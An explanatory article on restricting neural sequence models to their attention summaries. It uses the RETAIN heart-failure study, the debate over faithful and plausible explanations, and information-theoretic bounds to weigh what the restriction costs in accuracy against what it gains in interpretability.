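# Making a neural sequence model answer only from its attention summary: what accuracy it costs and what explanation it buys

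## How a sequence model is restricted to its attention summary

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered series of inputs, such as the words of a film review or the visits in a patient's medical record, and makes a prediction from them. Neural networks do this well, but it is hard to find out how they reached a given answer. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have tried to build part of the explanation into the network by making the prediction depend on a weighted sum of the inputs and showing the weights. A doctor can then see, for example, that one visit made up 70 per cent of the sum and another only 10.

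The restriction may reduce accuracy, since it removes some of the ways the network could compute its answer. How much it helps explain predictions is also disputed, because a visible weight need not be the reason for a prediction. Both effects depend a good deal on what goes into the sum and how the weights are set, and these vary among models called "attention" models.

### What a recurrent network carries from step to step

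Most of the models at issue contain a recurrent network. It works through the sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Cho, Courville and Bengio (2015), in *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks*, give a simple version of the update:

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that step, and $U$ and $W$ are tables of numbers that training adjusts. The function tanh squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1. The network uses the same $U$ and $W$ at every step, so it can process sequences of different lengths.

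The designer adds a readout, a final component that turns a vector into a prediction. In an example from *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (Cho, 2015), the network processes the whole text of a review, and the readout turns the final hidden state into probabilities that the review is positive, neutral or negative.

The simple update rewrites the entire state at every step, which makes it hard to hold on to anything for long. Practical networks therefore use gates. One common design, the gated recurrent unit, computes a candidate state $\tilde h_t$ and mixes it with the old one:

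$$h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and each entry of $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1. An entry near 0 leaves the matching part of the state almost unchanged, so the state can still hold a fact from the first visit at the fiftieth. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, uses gates to similar effect. A bidirectional network adds a second pass from the end of the sequence to the beginning and joins the two states at each step.

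The hidden state summarises all the input so far, which also makes it hard to interpret. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a single input word generally changes almost every one of the state's hundreds or thousands of units. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that a few units track something recognisable but most do not, and it got further by analysing the state as a whole. Many interpretability tools can also fail because they assume that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of possible states. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and Manning (2024) trained gated networks to repeat a sequence and found that the networks stored the item at each position at a different order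 of magnitude. The smallest networks had only this scheme, while larger ones had the directions as well.

Recurrence matters again in language models because of Mamba, which compresses all past context into a hidden state of fixed size (*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, 2026). Tools for reading such states have improved. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that the raw state of a model trained to recall stored pairs has no clear meaning, but that projecting it onto the vocabulary recovers the pairs. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) introduces a "state lens" that recovers nameable concepts from Mamba-2's recurrent state, though whether editing those concepts changes the model's behaviour depends on the task and on how and where the edit is made. The difficulty of reading recurrent states therefore reflects the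 limits of present tools as much as the networks themselves. These explanations are all post-hoc, computed after training for models not designed for inspection, whereas restricting the readout aims to make inspection part of the model's design.

### Attention, with numbers

Attention was introduced to make machine translation more accurate. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a hidden state for every source word and computed a new weighted sum of those states for each word of the translation. On English to French, with the same training sentences, the BLEU score (which measures overlap with human reference translations) rose from 17.82 to 26.75, and longer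 training raised it to 28.45.

Cho told his students the next year that "our goal is not to build an interpretable model", although he and his colleagues that same year listed poor interpretability among the problems that attention addresses. Shickel and Rashidi's review, *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), is about right that attention developed mainly for performance on language tasks, and that other researchers then noticed that the weights could serve as a window on the inputs.

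The computation has three parts. Start with one vector per step, $v_1, \dots, v_T$. A small scoring function, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network, assigns each step a number $e_t$. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The weighted sum of the vectors is then the attention summary, which many papers call the context vector:

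$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Take a patient with three visits, and suppose that the vectors are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1) and the scores 0, 1.95 and 0.69. The exponentials of the scores are about 1, 7 and 2, which add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The attention summary is

$$c = 0.1\,(2,0) + 0.7\,(1,3) + 0.2\,(0,1) = (0.9,\ 2.3)$$

A readout then multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by −1 and adds the results. The patient's score is 1.8 − 2.3 = −0.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.38.

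Because the readout is this simple, the score splits exactly into a contribution from each visit: 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the first, 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 for the second and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 for the third. These contributions are not proportional to the attention weights. The first visit has half the weight of the third, yet it moved the score twice as far and in the other direction. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a visit raised or lowered the predicted risk.

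The vectors $v_t$ could be hidden states or something much simpler, and the readout might receive other inputs besides $c$. These choices produce four arrangements, ranging from loosest to strictest.

### Arrangement 1: the readout receives the hidden state

$$\hat y = g(h_T) \quad\text{or}\quad \hat y = g(h_T, c)$$

The readout $g$ uses the hidden state, either alone or along with an attention summary. For example, the translator of Bahdanau and colleagues predicts each French word from the previous French word, the current attention summary and the decoder's hidden state.

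A person can inspect a model's attention weights, but they do not show everything behind a prediction if the hidden state also feeds the output. In translation, the weights often look very sensible. For "European Economic Area", they followed the reversed word order of the French phrase, although the training data did not mark which words correspond. But the translator's hidden state has already absorbed all the earlier summaries, so the weights for the current word cover only part of what went into predicting it. In a classifier that uses $h_T$ beside $c$, the prediction could in principle depend entirely on $h_T$, whatever the weights were.

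A model of this kind is unrestricted. In a restricted model, the readout receives only the attention summary. The drop in accuracy is how much worse the restricted model predicts than a comparable unrestricted model on a stated measure.

### Arrangement 2: the readout receives a weighted sum of hidden states

$$\hat y = g\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big), \qquad e_t = a(h_t)$$

This is the standard attention classifier for text. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) uses it with an LSTM and a readout that is a single matrix followed by softmax. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) still builds on the bidirectional version. *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) computes several weighted sums at once, so that different sums can cover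 different parts of a sentence. It also shades the words of restaurant reviews by weight, producing a heat map for a person to inspect.

Attention weights are hard to interpret because each applies to the hidden state at a word, which also carries information about other words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each of their states "contains information about the whole input sequence", with the emphasis on nearby words. In "the film was not good", a large weight on "good" applies to a state that already includes information about "not", and a large weight on the full stop may apply to a summary of the whole sentence. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the heavy weights their ordinary LSTM models placed on punctuation. Adding attention does not reveal how the hidden states mix their inputs.

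In the extreme case, the last step gets practically all the weight. The attention summary is then just $h_T$, and the model becomes the plain recurrent classifier again. Cho describes a version of this for translation, in which the network marks its final states and the scoring function learns to pick them out. The restriction in arrangement 2 therefore rules out very little. It should cause only a small loss of accuracy, and a small loss would not show that the weights explain anything.

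### Arrangement 3: the readout receives a weighted sum of separate inputs

$$v_t = E x_t, \qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T) = \text{network}(x_1,\dots,x_T), \qquad \hat y = g\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t v_t\Big)$$

Here $E$ is a table that converts each input into a vector, its embedding, independently of the other steps. A recurrent network still reads the whole sequence, but only to produce the weights. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built the best-known model of this type, *RETAIN*, for medical records and called it an inversion of standard attention.

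Each term of the sum now belongs to only one step. If the readout is linear up to its final conversion into a probability, the score splits into one contribution per visit, as in the three-visit example. A person can then inspect how much each visit contributed, and how much of that came from each diagnosis or drug recorded at it.

The contributions don't show why the model assigned the weights it did. Suppose the second visit got a weight of 0.7 because of a diagnosis at the first visit. The contributions are still 0.4 and −0.7, and neither shows the early diagnosis's influence on the later weight. They are exact only while the weights stay fixed, but in the real model a change to any input can shift every weight.

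The arrangement also limits how context can act. With ordinary attention weights, the word "not" can shrink the contribution of "good" almost to nothing, but it cannot make it negative, because a weight is never below zero. The word "not" would need a negative contribution of its own. (Choi and colleagues get round this with a second set of weights, which can be negative.)

### Arrangement 4: each score depends on its own step alone

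$$v_t = f(x_t), \qquad e_t = a(v_t), \qquad \hat y = g\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t v_t\Big)$$

Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, proposed this form, which has no recurrent network, partly because a computer can process all the steps at the same time. Each step's score and vector depend only on the input at that step, so in principle a person could list them once for every possible input. The other steps affect a step's weight only through the total in the softmax, so the ratio between two steps' weights never depends on the rest of the sequence.

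A model restricted to its attention summary cannot use the order of the steps, because swapping two steps leaves the same terms in the sum and so cannot change the prediction. Raffel and Ellis note that the model can tell the sequence X, X from Y, Y but not X, Y from Y, X. It can do very well on tasks where order does not matter. When Raffel and Ellis trained it to add or multiply particular numbers in sequences of 50 to 10,000 steps, it got 99.9 per cent of the additions and 99.4 per cent of the multiplications right, compared with 77.4 and 55.5 per cent for an unweighted average. They conceded that choosing tasks with no order in them was "somewhat disingenuous". Designers can recover some order by adding a position code to each input, as Shickel and Rashidi describe in networks for answering questions.

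Even in this strictest arrangement, Raffel and Ellis put further nonlinear layers after the sum. These layers mix the steps together again, so the output no longer splits into exact contributions from each step. Whether the readout is linear is a separate choice from the four arrangements, and it matters just as much to anyone who wants those contributions.

### How to measure the accuracy cost

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of cases the model gets right. It is misleading when one outcome is rare. For example, if one patient in ten develops heart failure, a model that always predicts "no" is 90 per cent accurate.

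Medical researchers therefore often prefer the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, as does the model that always answers "no".

Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, also grades the probabilities themselves. For $N$ yes-or-no cases with true answers $y_i$ (1 or 0) and predicted probabilities $p_i$, it is

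$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

and lower is better. The patient in the example had a predicted probability of 0.38, which costs 0.97 if she falls ill and 0.48 if she does not. A model can rank patients perfectly and still have a poor log loss because all its probabilities are too high, so a restricted model may match its rival on one measure and lose on the other. Choi and colleagues report both.

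For predictions that are themselves numbers, such as the next reading of a sensor, the usual measure is root mean squared error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}$$

Root mean squared error is in the same units as the predicted quantity and gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 average 2, but their root mean squared error is about 2.4.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

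Explanation quality has no measure as settled as those for accuracy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the most useful distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Mohankumar and colleagues apply this distinction to attention weights, which they consider faithful if a higher weight means a greater effect on the prediction, and plausible if the weights give a justification that a person can understand.

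An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the program works. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without revealing how the system reached its answers. In another of their examples, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, and users soon do better with the highlights than without them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness, or utility, as a third property that needs its own test.

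A restricted model's attention weights take part in its computation, but their faithfulness as an explanation still has to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must pass the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. They used attention as a cautionary example because researchers had by then been arguing for a year over whether its weights explain anything. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises that dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

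## The case that the restriction costs almost nothing

A recurrent network's hidden state lets the network judge each input in the context of the others, and it also holds the information the readout uses to make its prediction. Researchers who expect the restriction to reduce accuracy very little propose separating these two functions. Recurrent networks, as complicated as necessary, compute the attention weights, while the inputs reach the readout along a path short enough for a person to follow. If recurrent networks predict well mainly because they can judge which inputs matter in context, the separated model should predict about as well.

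RETAIN is the main evidence for this view. Choi and colleagues designed it for patient records, to avoid the usual choice in medicine between an accurate recurrent network and a less accurate logistic regression that a doctor can interpret.

### RETAIN in five steps

A patient's record is a series of visits, and each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The vector $x_j$ has one entry per code, which is 1 if a doctor recorded that code at visit $j$ and 0 if not. Suppose the model makes a prediction after visit $i$.

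Step 1 turns each visit into a shorter vector by a linear embedding:

$$v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$$

Each column of $W_{emb}$ is the vector for one code, so $v_j$ is the sum of the vectors for the codes recorded at visit $j$.

Step 2 computes one weight per visit. A recurrent network processes the visits from the latest back to the earliest, and a softmax turns its scores into attention weights:

$$g_i,\dots,g_1 = \text{RNN}_\alpha(v_i,\dots,v_1), \qquad e_j = w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha, \qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_i) = \text{softmax}(e_1,\dots,e_i)$$

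Step 3 uses a separate recurrent network, also in reverse, to compute a whole vector of weights for each visit:

$$h_i,\dots,h_1 = \text{RNN}_\beta(v_i,\dots,v_1), \qquad \beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

The vector $\beta_j$ has as many entries as $v_j$, each between −1 and 1. These are the weights that can be negative, so a code's effect can change sign with its context.

Step 4 forms the attention summary, and step 5 applies a linear readout:

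$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \hat y_i = \text{softmax}(W c_i + b)$$

For a single yes-or-no outcome such as heart failure, the logistic function takes the place of the last softmax.

Choi and colleagues give two reasons for running the networks backwards. The first, they suggest, is that doctors start from the present complaint and work back through the record. The second is that a forward network would give the first visit the same score however many visits followed, whereas a backward one can revise every score when a new visit arrives. Running backwards also means that when the second network reaches visit $j$, it has processed only that visit and later ones, so an early diagnosis cannot change $\beta$ for a later visit. It can change the later visit's $\alpha$ only through the softmax denominator.

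### What one code contributes

Because steps 1, 4 and 5 are all linear once the weights are known, the score splits into one amount for each code at each visit. Let $w$ be the row of $W$ for the outcome of interest, and $E_k$ the column of $W_{emb}$ for code $k$. The score before the logistic function is

$$s = b + w^\top c_i = b + \sum_j \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot v_j)$$

Step 1 gives $v_j = \sum_k x_{j,k} E_k$. Substituting this,

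$$s = b + \sum_j \sum_k \underbrace{\alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot E_k)\,x_{j,k}}_{\omega_{j,k}}$$

and $\omega_{j,k}$ is the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. For a code that is simply present or absent, $x_{j,k}$ is 1 or 0. For a measurement such as blood pressure it would be the measured value.

An invented patient visits her doctor twice. At the first visit, the doctor records an irregular heartbeat and a skin disorder. At the second, the doctor records the irregular heartbeat again and prescribes an anticoagulant. The code vectors are (3, 1) for the irregular heartbeat, (0, 1) for the skin disorder and (1, 2) for the anticoagulant. The networks produce $\alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\beta_1 = (0.5, 0.5)$ for the first visit, and $\alpha_2 = 0.8$ and $\beta_2 = (0.25, 0.5)$ for the second. The readout has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -2$.

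For the heartbeat at the first visit, $\beta_1 \odot E_k$ is (1.5, 0.5). Applying the readout gives 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, and multiplying by $\alpha_1$ gives a contribution of 0.5. The same arithmetic gives −0.1 for the skin disorder, 0.8 for the heartbeat at the second visit and −0.4 for the anticoagulant. The four contributions add up to 0.8, so the score is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and the predicted probability of heart failure is 0.23.

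One diagnosis therefore counts for more at the later visit, and the drug lowers the risk. A doctor could check both claims against what she knows. The two visits contribute 0.4 each in total, although the second has four times the attention weight of the first. Choi and colleagues suggest finding the influential visits by looking for the largest $\alpha$, which here would wrongly rank the second visit above the first.

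A referee for NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper and published its reviews, pointed out that the model uses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only as a product, so raising one and lowering the other in proportion leaves the attention summary unchanged. For the invented patient, visit weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with $\beta_1 = (0.2, 0.2)$ and $\beta_2 = (0.4, 0.8)$ give the same prediction and the same four contributions. An explanation for a doctor should therefore show the contributions.

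### The heart-failure test

The records came from Sutter Health, an American health system. Choi and colleagues selected 3,884 primary-care patients who had developed heart failure and 28,903 controls similar in age, sex and location. Each model received the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis, or before the same date for the controls. The test set was 15 per cent of the patients, or about 4,900 people, about 580 of whom would have had heart failure.

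Logistic regression and a feed-forward network with one hidden layer received only the number of times each code appeared, so neither could use the order of events. The plain recurrent network had two layers to match RETAIN's complexity. The remaining two models used attention over hidden states (arrangement 2). One computed its weights with a small feed-forward network, and the other used a reverse-time recurrent network like RETAIN's.

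The paper's appendix also tests the same models on predicting which diagnoses a doctor would record at a patient's next visit. It measures recall, the percentage of that visit's diagnoses that appear among the five or ten the model rates most likely.

| Model | Heart failure, AUC | Heart failure, log loss | Next visit, recall in top 5 | Next visit, recall in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7900 | 0.3269 | 43.15 | 55.84 |
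| Feed-forward network | 0.8256 | 0.2959 | 50.72 | 65.02 |
| Recurrent network | 0.8706 | 0.2577 | 55.18 | 69.09 |
| Attention over hidden states, feed-forward weights | 0.8624 | 0.2691 | 52.15 | 65.81 |
| Attention over hidden states, recurrent weights | 0.8717 | 0.2605 | 53.89 | 67.45 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 | 0.2562 | 54.25 | 67.74 |

In predicting heart failure, RETAIN and the recurrent network differ by 0.0001 in AUC, and RETAIN has slightly better log loss. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.008, so the test showed no loss of accuracy but could easily have missed a drop of 0.01 in AUC.

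Both attention baselines are less restricted than RETAIN because their sums contain hidden states, yet the one that computes its weights with a feed-forward network did worst of the four sequence models on both tasks. Computing the weights with a recurrent network instead brought the score back up. This fits the idea that the complexity belongs in the weights, but the evidence is weak. The difference on heart failure is about one standard error, and the weaker model also had one recurrent network where the others had two.

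RETAIN did slightly less well against the recurrent network in predicting the next visit. The recurrent network was ahead on every measure, by 0.9 percentage points in the top five and 1.35 in the top ten. Choi and colleagues give no standard errors, but they used all 263,683 patients in the dataset, which makes the test set about eight times as large, so chance is a less likely explanation. RETAIN still closed about nine tenths of the gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network, so "almost nothing" is a fair description of the loss, though it is probably not zero.

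RETAIN also took longer to train. It needed about 30 passes through the heart-failure data, compared with 10 for the recurrent network, and each pass took roughly the same time for both models.

Choi and colleagues tested whether RETAIN used the order of events by reversing the record of one heart-failure patient from the test set. The patient had skin problems for some time, then developed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7 per cent risk of heart failure from the original record. Reversing the visits put the heart problems long in the past and made the skin problems recent, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0 per cent. A model that only counts codes would give the same prediction for both orders. When they instead added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the original record, the predicted risk fell to 21.7 per cent.

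The reversal shows that order affects the score, but not that order improves the predictions. *Time-resolved trajectory of glucose lowering medications and cardiovascular outcomes* compared accuracy with and without the true order across a test set of 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes, using another recurrent network with attention. The AUC for heart failure was 0.807 with the drug histories in their true order, 0.808 with them inverted and 0.807 with them shuffled. For death, the inverted histories gave better predictions than the true order (0.794 against 0.752). The true order was significantly better than the inverted one for heart attack (0.811 against 0.799) and for a combined measure of heart attack, stroke, heart failure and death (0.911 against 0.892). That network received only drugs and times, so the result does not apply directly to RETAIN. But Choi and colleagues themselves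 noticed how well the feed-forward network did in the next-visit test with only counts from the last ten visits. They concluded that how often a disease occurred mattered more there than when it occurred, and a restricted model has less accuracy to lose on a task like that.

### How far one dataset can go

The experiment shows that, on at least one real clinical task, a model with an inspectable path from medical code to score can predict as well as a competent recurrent network. It is uncertain whether this holds for other tasks, because one research group ran both tests on records from one health system. Other researchers have since tried RETAIN on other data.

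One NIPS referee complained that the 18-month window ends at a diagnosis date that nobody would know in advance, which makes the test easier than real prediction. All six models had the same advantage, so the comparison is still partly fair, but an easy task can hide differences between models. If a few heart codes in the last visits provide most of the predictive information, almost any weighted sum could pick them out. The same referee thought it unfair to give logistic regression no information about time, since there are standard ways to include it. The omission may have exaggerated the sequence models' lead, but it doesn't affect whether RETAIN matched the recurrent network. Other referees noted that the evidence for interpretability was an illustration from a single patient, with no test of whether people understood the predictions better.

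It is also uncertain how strong a rival the recurrent network was.

Choi, Schuetz and colleagues (2017), in *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset*, used the same numbers of cases and controls and the same 18-month window as the RETAIN paper. Their recurrent network reached an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.8706 for the one that RETAIN matched. This gap is larger than any among the four sequence models in the RETAIN paper. Differences in data preparation or tuning could explain it. Choi and colleagues describe a random search over layer sizes and other settings for RETAIN, but list only the final values for the other models.

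Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, warns of this hazard in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She writes that researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own model than its rivals, and that the settings of one algorithm can matter more than the choice between algorithms. She is also the best-known defender of the broader claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and her case for it does not depend on RETAIN.

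### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can require more than 130 facts about a person, yet on data from one Florida county it was about as accurate as three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences. Another example comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. Different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. She adds that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts from a complex model, but that this is weak evidence about a model designed to be interpretable from the start.

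Her explanation for such cases begins with the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed in 2001 that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models in some class $\mathcal F$ whose loss $L$ is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R = \{\,f \in \mathcal F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

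The argument is that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which one can prove that the set contains a simpler model before looking for it.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, gives the geometrical version. It considers a class of complex models that includes a class of simpler ones, and assumes that every complex model lies within some distance δ of a simple one. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ are placed inside the Rashomon set, the set of accurate models, then each ball contains a simple model, which is accurate because the ball lies inside the set. There are therefore at least as many accurate simple models as there are balls that fit.

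Whether there is room for many balls depends largely on noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, calls a problem noisy if the same inputs can have different outcomes. Predicting heart failure is noisy, since two patients with identical records may fare differently. Noise makes the measured loss more variable, and complex models then do worse on new data, so the analyst chooses from a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

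Even if an accurate model exists under this restriction, finding it can be hard, as Rudin grants. RETAIN's slower training is a mild example of this difficulty.

### Whether Rudin would call RETAIN interpretable

Rudin has harshly criticized attention maps, the heat maps that highlight parts of an image. Her 2018 paper shows a picture of a husky with two nearly identical maps, one given as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare this to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the garden without explaining how.

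Many of those maps are post-hoc, but the complaint also applies to attention that is part of the model. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-authored, describes attention-based models as a type of interpretable model but criticizes them for showing only which parts of an image matter. The paper's own network compares parts of a bird with prototypes, which are parts of training images, and adds up the similarities to identify the species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. Other researchers have since built similar prototypes into recurrent networks.

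RETAIN partly addresses the complaint because it gives each code's contribution a sign and a size. Knowing that an anticoagulant lowered the score is more informative than knowing which visit was highlighted. However, the two recurrent networks that set the weights remain opaque. Rudin and colleagues broadly define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it or its predictions easier to understand, and RETAIN meets that definition. They also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partly interpretable ones. RETAIN would be partly interpretable, and they prefer fully interpretable models for most problems with tabular data.

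### Whether the argument carries over to sequences

Most of Rudin's evidence concerns tabular data, where each column, such as age, number of previous offences or history of stroke, means something by itself. Rudin and colleagues contrast this with raw data, which they say includes pixels, sound, text, time series and medical records. They accept that neural networks have an advantage on raw data, but claim that an interpretable neural network can keep it. They support this claim mainly with work on images.

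By 2025 the argument depended on how noisy the data are rather than on what type of data they are. Rudin now writes that complex networks dominate vision and language because those problems are not noisy. A picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. If so, the argument should hold for patient records but offer little support for text. Language tasks also differ in noise, however. The words of a film review mostly determine whether it is favourable, whereas the start of a sentence leaves the next word open.

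Medical records fit neither version neatly, because the data are raw and the outcomes are noisy. In the heart-failure test, logistic regression had an AUC 0.08 below the recurrent network's, which is a large gap for a noisy problem. Rudin could reply that she considers purely linear models too simple for most medical questions, and she could point to a study she cites in which logistic regression did as well as deep networks on medical records. The referee's point about missing time information would also support her.

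There is good evidence that sequence problems can have many equally good models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 15 recurrent networks to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of 703,782 American patients. The networks used three kinds of recurrent unit, with five random starting points for each. They scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure suited to rare outcomes. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Performance fell by very different amounts, even among networks that differed only in their random starting point, so the networks had evidently learned to rely on different things. In a preliminary test, the constraint of training without any time stamps did not make a network's predictions worse on ordinary data.

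However, all 15 were ordinary recurrent networks, and leaving out an input is a different constraint from limiting the readout to a weighted sum. Inferring a good restricted model from many good recurrent networks requires the closeness assumption that every good recurrent network has a restricted model nearby. A weighted sum of hidden states easily satisfies this assumption because the model can put all its weight on the last state. RETAIN adds up separate visits, and whether such a sum can come close to anything a recurrent network computes is a mathematical question that can't be answered by counting good models.

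## The case that a summary must lose something

A restricted model computes its attention summary from the same internal state that an unrestricted readout could use directly, so the summary can lose information about the outcome but can't add any. Researchers who expect the restriction to reduce accuracy start from this fact, and information theory gives the exact increase in log loss.

### The price in log loss

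Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the full state (all the network's hidden states) and $C$ the attention summary, which is a function of $S$. Assume for now that the readout can be any function.

Suppose that a fraction $p(y|s)$ of the patients in state $s$ have outcome $y$, and that the readout gives this outcome the probability $q(y|s)$. The average log loss for these patients is

$$-\sum_y p(y|s)\ln q(y|s) = -\sum_y p(y|s)\ln p(y|s) + \sum_y p(y|s)\ln\frac{p(y|s)}{q(y|s)}$$

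The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The best readout therefore outputs the true probabilities, a standard result that *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) also derives. Its loss, averaged over all states, is the conditional entropy $H(Y|S)$, which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who has the state. By the same reasoning, a readout that receives only $C$ can get no lower than $H(Y|C)$. The difference is

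$$H(Y|C) - H(Y|S) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|S,C) = I(Y;S|C)$$

The first step holds because the summary $C$ is a function of the state $S$, so $C$ adds no information once $S$ is known. The second step is the definition of conditional mutual information, which measures how much the state reduces uncertainty about the outcome when the summary is already known.

This quantity is zero exactly when any two states with the same summary also have the same outcome probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the summary could keep only one number, the patient's risk, without increasing log loss. Arrangement 2 can also match any readout of the last hidden state by putting all its weight on that state. So the derivation proves only that the best possible loss cannot improve, and it may stay the same.

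When the loss is real, its size depends on the measure. For example, two equally common groups of patients might have risks of 10 per cent and 50 per cent but records that produce the same summary. The best readout of that summary predicts a 30 per cent risk for everyone. Log loss rises from 0.51 to 0.61, and the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.5 because the model can no longer rank patients by risk. But the share of correct yes-or-no answers stays at 70 per cent, because either answer is right for half of the second group.

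Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, study the same difference for other losses. Giving a predictor only a degraded version of its input never lowers the best achievable loss. They generalise an earlier result which, for losses that do not vary too wildly, limits the increase to a multiple of the square root of the conditional mutual information. A summary that keeps everything relevant to the outcome therefore does not raise the best achievable loss on those measures either.

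### Information that is present but out of reach

Any real readout is limited to certain functions. RETAIN's is linear, so it may fail to use information that the summary contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's sense the encrypted message contains all the information in the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't.

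They make this precise by fixing a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear readouts followed by a logistic function. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|C)$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach from $C$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ the lowest it can reach with no input. The usable information, which they call predictive $\mathcal V$-information, is the improvement:

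$$I_{\mathcal V}(C\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|C)$$

If the family includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it can be much lower. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this happens when a representation encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

The price of the restriction now splits into two parts. Provided that the family includes readouts that ignore the input and output a fixed probability,

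$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|C) - H(Y|S) = \underbrace{I(Y;S|C)}_{\text{absent from the summary}} + \underbrace{I(Y;C) - I_{\mathcal V}(C\to Y)}_{\text{present, but out of reach}}$$

A better readout can recover the second part but never the first.

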